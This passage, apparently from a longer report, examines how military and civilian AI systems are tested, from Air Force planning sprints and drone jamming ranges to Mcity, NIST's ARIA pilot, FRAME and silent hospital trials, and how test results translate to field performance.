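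The published figures don't include the share of viable plans from crews who used the tools. Operational testing is meant to measure this, and the organisers designed their demonstrations around it. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as about 80 per cent solutions and a good starting point. This assessment is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the crews noticed what was wrong with the other 20 per cent.

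DASH 3 provides some evidence that, with well-prepared data, a good tool can draft plausible plans for an unfamiliar problem much faster than a stretched crew, and probably with fewer errors. It provides little evidence of how the same tool would compare with experienced staff working on their own networks. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

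### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the organisers combined the functions from the first three sprints in a larger exercise, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One company's tool identified possible actions against an object, a second's matched weapons to it, and a third's built the full plan around that match. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. Space Force members worked in the crews for the first time.

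A chain like this is a harder test than its parts, because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. A viability rate for the whole chain would therefore be more informative than anything from the earlier sprints. The official account, Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), doesn't include one. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and early trends showed a marked gain in speed.

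Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, gave the most specific figure. He said that a week earlier the crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could do five or six. But the crew had also gained a week's practice. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the tool and half without, then swap them, so that practice helps both conditions equally.

The developers sat behind the operators and changed the software as complaints came in. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the exercise, reported a remarkable rise in both the volume and the quality of plans during the second week. This is a very good way to improve software but a less good way to measure it, because the people judging the tool have helped to design it and know how it behaves. They have become something like the "golden" crews that the Pentagon's AI office tells testers to avoid.

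Another sprint followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, and that software scored each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools. Scoring both kinds of run should make a proper comparison possible, but the article gives no scores. If a tool passes, the organisers intend to move it onto classified networks, where a second test on real data would show how far the Las Vegas results hold.

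### Exercises and toolboxes

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has tested AI inside its own headquarters. Since 2020 it has run exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which its staff use Maven, software that detects objects in images and video, to find targets and pass them to artillery and aircraft. The staff, the headquarters and the software's developers stay largely the same from one exercise to the next, so the corps can see whether an update has helped. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studied the exercises in 2024, reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of a cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

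That comparison spans two decades in which sensors and communications also improved, and it measures how many targets a cell can handle, not how accurately the software recognises them. Much the same applies to Maven's use in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Maven together with Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The figure shows that the software can work at the pace of a war, but not how many of the targets were wrong.

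Britain and the United States have tested whether AI used in one place can also be used in another. *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory (Dstl), describes two trials of a shared "toolbox" for collecting images, labelling them and training recognition software in the field. In November 2022 a joint team of 30 specialists took the toolbox to a large American exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Four weeks later some of them used it on Salisbury Plain in England with a swarm of British drones. They retrained a model at the ground station and loaded the new version onto the drones in flight.

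The trials tested how quickly a team can adapt a system to new ground, which a fixed dataset can't do. Dstl doesn't report how well the software recognised objects before and after retraining, so the trials show that the process works but not how much it helps. Updating a model in flight also leaves hardly any time to test the new version. The team did write "model cards" that set out each algorithm's strengths and weaknesses, so that users would know when not to rely on it.

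### Ranges with jamming

The war in Ukraine has shown that drones must work while an enemy jams their navigation and radio links, but many have never had to. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited five companies to a range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska for four days of tests against simulated jamming. According to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025), most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory setting before. With a few exceptions, the systems struggled at first to hold targets and follow their routes. Jamming caused some of the failures and immature technology the rest. Several companies had made progress by the fourth day.

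The officials wanted to watch the companies fail and see which ones could return the next morning with an improved version. That is useful to know about a supplier, particularly when the opponent keeps changing its methods, but four days of repairs provide little evidence of how the final version would perform against a jammer that wasn't in the test.

Small companies seldom get such chances. Jamming can disrupt other people's navigation and communications, so testers need approval under Pentagon rules and those of the federal aviation and communications regulators. To make access easier, the Army opened five ranges to companies in August 2026, including firms with no government partner. *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (Sampson, 2026) lists sites in Utah, Arizona, Mississippi, Michigan and Morocco. Companies apply through a website, though the Army can't guarantee a particular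 place or date. The Army planned a jamming event for September at Camp Grayling in Michigan, modelled on conditions in Ukraine and likely to recur every quarter. By October the Air Force was joining the effort, according to *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026).

This provides the access that research planners had said was needed, and it will probably catch many basic faults before soldiers encounter them. It produces comparable evidence only if the ranges also supply common procedures and scoring. A company that hires a range for its own trial can choose the conditions and leave failures unreported.

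### Testing at the front in Ukraine

In July 2025 Brave1, a government-backed organisation that supports Ukrainian defence companies, invited foreign firms to send their products for testing at the front. Each firm trains Ukrainian soldiers, usually online, and receives a report after they use its product in combat. Brave1's priorities included air defence, interceptor drones and AI-guided weapons.

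Combat exposes a system to conditions that testers can't reproduce on a range. The enemy, rather than the testers, chooses the jamming and changes it after studying what worked the day before. The users may be exhausted or new to the job. Equipment has to survive mud, bad roads and improvised repairs, and it has to share radio frequencies with everything else nearby. A drone that performs well for a company's own pilots in Alaska may turn out to need a spare part, a software licence or an hour of calm that soldiers in a trench don't have.

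Combat is nevertheless a poor way to measure a system's performance. Soldiers often can't inspect what they hit, so there are few confirmed results to check a system's output against. Ukrainian drone units earn points for equipment by uploading video of successful strikes, which produces excellent records of hits. Crews have less reason to document a drone that lost its signal and crashed, because it earns no points. Units also choose when to use a new system. It will look better than the old one if they save it for clear days and easy targets, and worse if they send it where the old one keeps failing. An enthusiastic report that a firm receives from one brigade may mostly reflect how that brigade used the system.

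Units could fix some of these problems by logging every launch, including aborted ones, and by choosing at random between two drones when either could fly the mission. Commanders would accept random choice only when they don't know which drone is better, and even then the result may be out of date within weeks as the enemy adapts.

The ethical objection to testing in combat is that soldiers and civilians bear the risk, while the foreign company gets data and can advertise its product as proven in combat. If an unproven system fails, a soldier may die who would have lived with a familiar one, and soldiers under orders can hardly refuse to take part. A guidance error may kill civilians who never agreed to the test. International law already requires some care beforehand, since Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined the protocol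 to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful.

Ukraine defends testing new systems in combat on the grounds that its soldiers are already fighting and need better equipment now. That is a strong reason to send them systems that have passed tests on a range, but a weak reason to skip those tests. If a jammer in Michigan could have revealed a fault in an afternoon, nobody learns anything more by discovering it at the front.

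### Who judges the results?

In most of these trials, the organisation that runs the programme also reports how well the trial went. Congress wanted someone outside the programme to report on major American weapons, so in 1983 it created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of every major acquisition programme and reports to Congress each year, while the armed services carry out the tests. DASH is an experiment, not a major acquisition programme, so DOT&E doesn't have to approve its test plans.

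On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cut by citing an internal review, which found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports a claimed saving of $300 million a year. Even on the largest count of abolished posts, nearly 100, that is about $3 million per post, so salaries can explain only a small part of the saving, and the rest would have to come from contractors and other spending.

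The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but concludes that it left the office able to oversee less, and less closely. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They also said that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

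Counts of the Pentagon testing office's staff vary with the method. GAO lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and a partial recovery to 45 the following January. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the earlier staff at 94 people, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had merged or ended, so weaker scrutiny does not explain the whole drop.

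The gap is widest on the "middle tier", a fast route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. Staff also worry that the services could choose the fast route to avoid operational tests.

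Nobody has yet counted the faulty weapons that the office would have caught before the cut, and the Pentagon has not shown that any weapon arrived sooner because of the cut. GAO's evidence on risk comes largely from the office's remaining staff, who know the work best but have an interest in the office's size. Any harm would take years to appear, and there would be fewer test reports to reveal it. Senator Warren's office (2026) has pointed out in a letter that when a test report is classified, the law also requires a public version.

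An earlier GAO audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), notes that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but the auditors think testing usually reveals that the original plan was unrealistic. They propose involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles, with user feedback throughout and with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of the system.

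GAO compared the Pentagon's binding policies with these practices, which it had taken from leading companies. The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment reflected some of the practices, but those for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO also found no sign of the practices in the strategy documents of the programmes it selected. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that developers had historically not learned a test's results until the report was signed. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. By then, Hegseth had issued another memorandum, in November, calling for less test oversight and simpler requirements.

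DASH already does much of what GAO recommends, since users and developers work together from the first day and repeat the cycle within hours. But it lacks an evaluator with no stake in the result, which is the role DOT&E was created to fill. Outsiders could score the final demonstrations without slowing the two weeks of work before them.

### Rules for AI models

Much military AI falls outside weapons programmes. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of October 2026. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, writes the guidance on their safety, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO found that CDAO had too few of the right staff and that the forum where the organisations are meant to settle problems lacked defined roles and a meeting schedule. Officials told GAO that CDAO's responsible-AI division was there to speed adoption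 by building trust through rigorous testing. Those two aims can conflict when a system does badly in tests.

Recent policy has backed speed more strongly than testing. A strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive testing rules not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers but argue that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They point out that it missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. A presidential memorandum in June made reliability and control one of its four aims but named no office to secure them and directed no money to the work. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushing adoption can be self-defeating, because operators avoid systems when nobody has identified how they fail. Thirty days may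 be enough to run a new model through stored tasks, but it leaves little time for a trial like DASH, which takes two weeks once the scenarios, crews and data are ready. Trials of AI agents that act over many steps would take even longer.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered a more systematic approach. The department must set up a team under CDAO to assess the AI models it uses, and produce a common framework for assessing current and future models. The team was due by June 2026 and the framework a year later, so the 30-day rule applies for at least a year without the framework.

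The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems at the Pentagon. Under the plan, the department would first work out the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. The plan set no budget or opening date. A shared facility like this could test every new model in the same scenarios with the same scoring. Because it would be a simulation, its results would still need to be checked against tests with real crews and equipment.

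The next opportunity to change these rules is the defence act for fiscal 2027. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text and the House published a version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two versions still differed, so the act was not yet law.

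## How do civilian test beds for AI work?

The Air Force organised DASH, entered its own team and scored the results. Civilian test beds more often separate these roles. A company or research group supplies the system, and a university, regulator or standards institute sets the tasks and judges the outcome. Some test beds are physical sites such as test tracks. Others offer testing as a service to industry, try out products under a regulator's supervision, or recruit people to use a system and report what happened. Hospitals also run silent trials, in which a system processes live patient data but clinicians don't see its output.

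### Mcity

The University of Michigan opened Mcity, a small artificial town for testing vehicles, in Ann Arbor in 2015. It has a 1,000-foot main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Mcity (2026) reports $50 million of research funding in five years from the Department of Transportation, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA. Since October 2024, researchers have been able to run tests on the track from their own laboratories. In December 2024, Mcity released a free digital twin of the site.

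Mcity's *Get Remote Access* describes the first remote test. A group at Purdue University, which has no track of its own, ran its planning software about 250 miles from Mcity. The software chose a path and sent it to Mcity, where a real car followed it. The car's position went back to Purdue and to TeraSim, a traffic simulator based on driving in Ann Arbor. TeraSim moved virtual cars around the real one. The real car braked for the virtual cars, and a planning mistake could not cause a collision with another driver. The delay in the link was "on the edge of acceptable", but the Purdue group used the data to make the car brake more smoothly.

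Mcity also writes that the changes reduced the "time to collision" in almost all scenarios. A shorter time to collision leaves less time to react, so taken literally, this would mean the changes made the car more dangerous. Mcity probably means that the time increased, or that the number of close calls fell, but a reader can't tell without figures.

A University of Washington team also used the site to test software that controls traffic lights, with 25 to 100 per cent of vehicles sending it data. A Texas A&M group used a simulated camera feed to work on judging distance from a single camera. In all these cases engineers were improving their own software, so the tests were developmental. A $5.1 million NSF grant paid for the remote access, and Michigan Engineering's *Mcity opens for remote testing of autonomous vehicle technologies* (2024) reports a plan to help ten academic teams in the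 first year.

Researchers can also use Mcity to test self-driving systems independently. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put Autoware, a free self-driving program that many researchers use, through two tests in the simulated town. The first resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues graded each situation by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers do, and ran it three times. A collision in any run meant failure.

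Autoware passed six of the 14 tests. Its collision rate varied widely across the eight it failed. It hit a pedestrian who crossed the road away from a crossing in 79 per cent of runs, but collided in fewer than 3 per cent of runs when turning left across traffic. A developer would need these rates more than the number of passes.

The second test measures how often the car crashes in ordinary traffic. Serious events are so rare that waiting for them would take millions of simulated miles. The simulator therefore makes other drivers' dangerous moves more common and compensates by giving each resulting crash less weight. If it makes a move 1,000 times more frequent, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 330,000 miles, according to Michigan's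 crash records.

Crash records miss many minor bumps, while the simulator counted impacts below 5 miles an hour, so the true ratio may be smaller than 1,000. On the other hand, the testers gave Autoware the exact position of every nearby object instead of making it find them with its sensors, so the estimate leaves out crashes that perception errors would have caused.

The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a path around an encroaching car and then froze, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

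The tests on the physical track were much smaller. A Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software faced ten situations involving a dummy car or a dummy child on a low robotic platform, and passed them all. This is weak evidence of safety, because a car that fails one such situation in ten on average would still pass all ten about a third of the time. But the testers only had to attach a satellite positioning receiver to the car and did not need access to Tesla's software. A university can therefore test a commercial car without its maker's help, which matters if makers are reluctant to submit their products.

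### The National Science Foundation's planned test beds

In 2025 NSF announced planning grants for "AI-ready test beds" in several fields. The grants totaled just over $2 million, less than half of what NSF had spent on remote access at Mcity. That is enough for teams to design facilities and find partners, but probably not to build and staff several of them.

Most of the projects NSF describes would build on existing facilities. Rutgers University leads one that would use AI to manage radio traffic on COSMOS, a wireless network in West Harlem that researchers can reprogram. Cornell University plans to test farming tools under real growing conditions at its existing agricultural test bed. Michigan would extend Mcity to delivery drones, robotaxis and automated charging. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, leads a project on disaster response that would combine robots, sensors and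 live data to help search and rescue teams.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviews the government's progress, as of 27 August 2026, on the White House plan that called for such test beds. It lists NSF's test beds as funded but mentions no new site that has opened. The review found that, across the plan's 103 recommendations, agencies had made the most progress where they could comply by publishing a document or a call for proposals, and the least where someone had to build something. For now, the working facilities are the existing sites, including COSMOS and Mcity, and the new test beds are proposals to extend them.

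Farming and disaster response also show why one test bed design won't suit every application. A weeding robot can have perhaps one full trial per crop per season, so a few years of testing may include only one drought. Disaster-response testers can't schedule an earthquake, so they must either run exercises, in which they know where the victims are, or wait for a real emergency, in which the victims' locations are unknown.

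### The EU's shared facilities

In 2023 the European Union started four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities where companies can test AI systems: AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, TEF-Health for health care, agrifoodTEF for farming and food, and CitCom.ai for cities. The European Commission and the member states jointly fund the networks, which have a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Each network links existing laboratories, hospitals, farms or city districts in several countries.

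The networks work like a testing service. A company with a nearly finished product picks what it needs from a catalogue, such as time on a production line for a robot or a hospital trial for diagnostic software. Staff at the site help plan and run the trial, and small companies can pay a reduced price. The company gets access to equipment and users it could not afford by itself. Public authorities hope that, as a result, more European AI products will reach the market and fewer will fail there.

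The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, examined the wider AI programme in *EU Artificial Intelligence Ambition* (2024). It found that shared infrastructure meant to help smaller firms, including these facilities, had been slow to start. The audit came too early in the networks' five years to judge their results. A later evaluation could easily count customers and services, but those counts would measure only demand for subsidised testing. To find out whether the tests help, evaluators would have to track the products in use and compare their faults with those of similar products that had not gone through a facility.

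Serving customers also conflicts with producing public evidence. A company that buys a test has good reasons to keep a bad result to itself, just as it does when it hires an Army range. If the facilities published results by type of product without naming the companies, everyone could learn which kinds of failure are common.

### Trials with a regulator or public body

In 2024, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for medical AI meant mainly to find where existing rules and evidence requirements don't fit. That December it named five products for the pilot. One drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report, another predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will get worse, and a third monitors other AI products in use for signs of declining performance.

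For each product, the regulator has to settle a question about evidence before it can judge similar ones. Testers can score a diagnosis as right or wrong, but two radiologists may write different summaries of the same scan and both be right. The regulator must decide which errors in a summary count, and whether an invented finding is worse than an omitted one. For the lung disease tool, it needs to know what kind of explanation lets a clinician recognise a bad prediction. For the monitoring product, it must settle whether the maker, the hospital or the regulator has to act when performance falls.

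The pilot's five products are too few to estimate how often medical AI fails, and taking part doesn't count as approval. The lessons from the pilot are mainly about what manufacturers should have to prove and how they could prove it. These lessons are useful to future applicants if the regulator publishes them in enough detail for companies outside the pilot to follow. A second round of the Airlock started in 2025.

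Singapore's government ran a broader and quicker exercise, the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Its AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority set up the pilot in early 2025, pairing 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested applications that organisations already used or were preparing to use, in fields including health care and finance. Each pair decided which risks mattered and how to measure them.

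The organisers published their lessons that May. The testers had to begin with the system's particular use, because a general list of AI risks included many that didn't apply and omitted some that did. Hardly anyone had suitable test data ready, so the pairs had to create it, sometimes using AI. Checking only the final answer often wasn't enough, because if a program searches documents, picks out passages and then writes a reply, any of the three steps can cause a wrong reply. The pairs also used language models to grade large numbers of outputs, which was practical only if people checked the grades against their own.

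FRESH's developers had the same trouble tracing faults. The lessons come from volunteers who let outsiders examine their products. Each pair chose its own measures, so the pilot can't show whether one application was safer than another or how common any fault is.

### ARIA: one application, three kinds of test

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) comes closest to testing whether a scripted test predicts what people will experience. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal around someone's diet, and planning a trip. These tasks are harmless substitutes for more serious ones. The plot, for example, stands in for private or dangerous information that a program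 must not reveal (NIST, 2025).

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script of prompts, such as asking the meal planner for hamburgers and hot dogs that a person with coeliac disease could eat. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to suggest an ingredient the user is allergic to. In field testing, people planned a meal or trip of their own choice, exchanged as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators read the conversations from all three levels and answered set questions about them.

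*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It reports three examples, based on 196 sessions with 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. The table's last column averages only the five questions that annotators answered in both model testing and field testing, so it is the fairest one to compare with the first column.

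| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Field testing, shared questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The script made the trip planner and the television guide look safer than they did with ordinary users, and made the meal planner look much worse. If this pattern held more widely, evaluators could not correct scripted scores by a fixed amount, because the direction of the error would vary from one system to another.

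Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble what people ask. The first reason can't explain much of the gap, because annotators also found far fewer problems in the field conversations, averaging 2.84 on the same five questions. The script seems a more likely cause. Several of its prompts begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks", as if they continued a conversation, which would be confusing if the application received each one alone.

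The meal planner's high score in model testing could also be due to chance, because it rests on a small sample. The overall risk score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from one short script. Greenberg and colleagues did not calculate margins of error, and they warn against using the scores to rank the applications, which had different tasks anyway.

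The annotators' judgements were also uncertain. NIST asked them whether the application had broken one of its rules, and in 111 of 741 answers they could not tell. It can be hard to decide, for example, whether naming a character's later love interest breaks a rule against "spoilers".

The field testing also took place in what NIST itself describes as "pseudo-real world" conditions rather than in real use. The testers were following instructions and didn't have to cook the meal or catch the train. They reported in a questionnaire how likely they would be to do so, which measures their confidence in the plan but not whether it would have worked. The pilot's results would be too limited to support certification, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme.

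NIST is meanwhile expanding tests that involve no users, which biometricians call technology evaluations. Its *AITE Overview* describes a new programme that runs models on hidden datasets, such as 3,000 trials of recognising public emergencies in images. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, is a guide to building evaluations for particular uses.

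### FRAME: the same scenarios with people and with scripts

The gaps between ARIA's scripted and field results are hard to explain because NIST changed the requests, the length of the conversations and part of the scoring between the two tests. Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who both worked on the plan for ARIA, have since proposed a tidier comparison. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University.

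FRAME would give the same scenarios to a large panel of people working remotely and to an automated script. Human annotators and a language model would then each grade both sets of sessions using the same criteria, producing four sets of scores. If the same annotators score the panel's sessions worse than the script's, the difference must come from how people use the system. If the annotators and the language model score the same sessions differently, the difference comes from the grading.

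The panel members also record whether they used the system's answer, corrected it, ignored it or went back to their old way of working. Schwartz and Waters call the variety in people's behaviour "user entropy" and argue that most tests wrongly treat it as noise. A freight company, for instance, might learn that a program plans routine deliveries well by itself, but that dispatchers rewrite its plans whenever a road closes.

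*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) describes a six-stage procedure for choosing what such a trial should measure. It begins with asking the people concerned what they worry about and ends with monitoring after the test. In the paper's example, a school is considering a chatbot, and its teachers fear that they and their pupils will stop thinking for themselves. The evaluators first choose something observable that would reflect this fear, such as how often a teacher uses the chatbot's material without reviewing it. They then design classroom tasks in which this could happen, and keep checking for it once the chatbot is in use. An accuracy score would not measure this problem and might hide it, since people have less reason to check a program that is usually right.

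FRAME is still mainly a design, and Schwartz and Waters report no trial results. Several of its features could weaken the evidence. Sponsors help to design the scenarios, so they might steer a trial away from likely failures. Participants describe their own behaviour and may misremember it or make it sound better than it was, although the system also logs their sessions. A remote volunteer acting as a dispatcher doesn't face the pressures of the real job, such as an angry customer on the telephone. But if FRAME runs many systems through both streams, researchers could calculate the rank correlation between scripted and human results, which they can't do with the three examples from ARIA.

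### Silent trials in hospitals

In ARIA, people use the AI system without real consequences. A silent trial runs the system on real patients' data, but nobody uses its output. Like the Navy's room at Pearl Harbor, the trial receives live data but is cut off from operations.

Suppose a hospital wants to test a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team first fixes the software version, the score that triggers an alarm and the definition of a correct warning. If they chose these after seeing the results, they could make almost any program look good. Engineers then connect the program to the hospital's live records and send its output to a database that the patients' doctors and nurses cannot open.

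For weeks or months, the program assesses each patient as the data arrive, with some test results late and some entries missing. Staff don't see its alarms and treat everyone as usual. Afterwards, reviewers who haven't seen the program's output decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Analysts compare these answers with the alarms, overall and by ward and patient group. The hospital can then reject the program, repair it and repeat the trial, or let staff start using it.

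Such a trial measures accuracy on the hospital's current patients rather than on old, cleaned records. It shows how many alarms a nurse would get in a shift and whether they would come early enough to be useful, since a correct warning doesn't help if it arrives an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. It also reveals problems with incoming data, such as a laboratory changing its units or a scanner's images not arriving at weekends.

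In *The Silent Trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model they had built that used ultrasound images to identify infants whose swollen kidneys were due to an obstruction. On past cases, the model had a 0.90 probability of ranking a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above one without. In the silent trial this fell to 0.50, no better than chance, though no patient received worse care as a result. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on the same measure in two further sets of silent trial data.

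A silent trial can't show how the program affects clinicians' decisions, because they never see its output. If they did, they might ignore a correct warning, or trust a wrong one and stop looking for the real cause. Only a trial in which clinicians see the output can measure these effects.

Ordinary care can also distort the accuracy figures. If the program flags a patient and a doctor independently gives antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis. The alarm then counts as false, although it may have been right. Reviewers can reduce this problem by looking at why the doctor acted, but they can't know what would have happened without treatment.

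Hiding the program's output from clinicians can create an ethical problem. If the program marks a bleed on a brain scan that the radiologist has missed, someone reviewing the output that day may be able to save the patient. The hospital should decide beforehand who reviews the output during the trial and when they must alert the clinician. Each alert makes the trial slightly less silent, but withholding the finding could allow serious harm.

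### Openness and opponents

Civilian test beds can usually publish more than military ones. NIST published ARIA's prompts, instructions and questionnaires, so another laboratory could repeat much of the pilot and check whether the script caused the meal planner's odd result. Liu and colleagues published the faults they found in Autoware, and anyone can download the simulated town to test a new version of the software. The Air Force could release DASH's scoring rules and the scores of all the tools, but its classified networks and real plans will stay secret.

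Whether test results are made public still depends on the organisation in charge. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the results of a 2024 red-teaming exercise linked to ARIA never became public.

Civilian testers can also follow outcomes more easily than military testers. A hospital can check its records months later to see which patients became ill. By contrast, nobody flew the plans made in DASH, and results in combat are hard to confirm.

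Civilian sites mostly lack an opponent with a strong reason to defeat the system. ARIA's red-teamers tried to break the rules of a meal planner because NIST had asked them to. Mcity's virtual drivers cut in aggressively, but they do not study the car's weaknesses and return with a better method, as a jamming crew or a criminal gang would. The nearest civilian equivalents are in fields such as fraud and computer security, where attackers also adapt.

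Civilian sites also can't obtain some of the data that matter for military use. They have confidential records of their own, such as hospital patients' scans, but a public test bed won't have recordings of an enemy's radar or pictures of its newest vehicles. A recogniser could do very well on Mcity's streets or Cornell's fields without being tested on a deliberately disguised object.

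## What does a test result imply about performance in the field?

A recogniser's score on Mcity's streets measures how well it performed under the conditions there. Applying the score somewhere else requires an argument about how the two places differ, and some of that argument is arithmetic. The worked examples with the moorland recogniser below use invented numbers.

### The mix of conditions

A system's overall success rate is a weighted average. Testers multiply the share of trials in each condition by the success rate in that condition, then add up the products:

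overall success = Σ (share of trials in the condition) × (success rate in the condition)

Suppose testers run 1,000 searches with the recogniser, mostly in fine weather, and a rescue service then uses it through the winter. The invented results are:

| Weather | Successes in the test | Success rate | 95% interval | Share of test | Share of field use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 855 of 900 | 95% | 93–96% | 90% | 40% |
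| Haze | 48 of 80 | 60% | 49–70% | 8% | 40% |
| Snow | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% | 2% | 20% |

The test average is 0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 30, or 90.9 per cent. With the field's mix of weather, the same three success rates average 0.40 × 95 + 0.40 × 60 + 0.20 × 30, or 68 per cent. The recogniser performs the same in each kind of weather, so the 23-point drop comes entirely from the change in the weather mix.

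Testers can do the second calculation, called reweighting, before anyone uses the system in the field. It is valid if the test included every condition that occurs in the field and the success rate within each condition is the same in the test as in the field. The Mcity researchers used the same principle to estimate Autoware's crash rate.

Reweighting can fail when the test omits a condition that occurs in the field. If freezing fog makes up a tenth of field searches and the test had none, searches in fog could add between zero and ten percentage points to the field average, so the forecast widens from 68 per cent to a range of 61 to 71. Reweighting can also fail when a condition is more severe in the field than in the test. If the haze was thin in the test but is thick in the field, the success rate in haze might be 40 per cent instead of 60, which would lower the field average to 60 per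 cent. This failure is harder to notice because there would be no sign of it in the test data.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The test average of 90.9 per cent has a margin of error of about 2 points, but the forecast of 68 per cent has one of about 6, because a fifth of it depends on only 20 flights in snow. If the testers had split the same 1,000 searches 400, 400 and 200, the margin would have been about 2.5 points. A test bed should therefore run more trials in bad weather than it would get by testing in whatever weather occurs.

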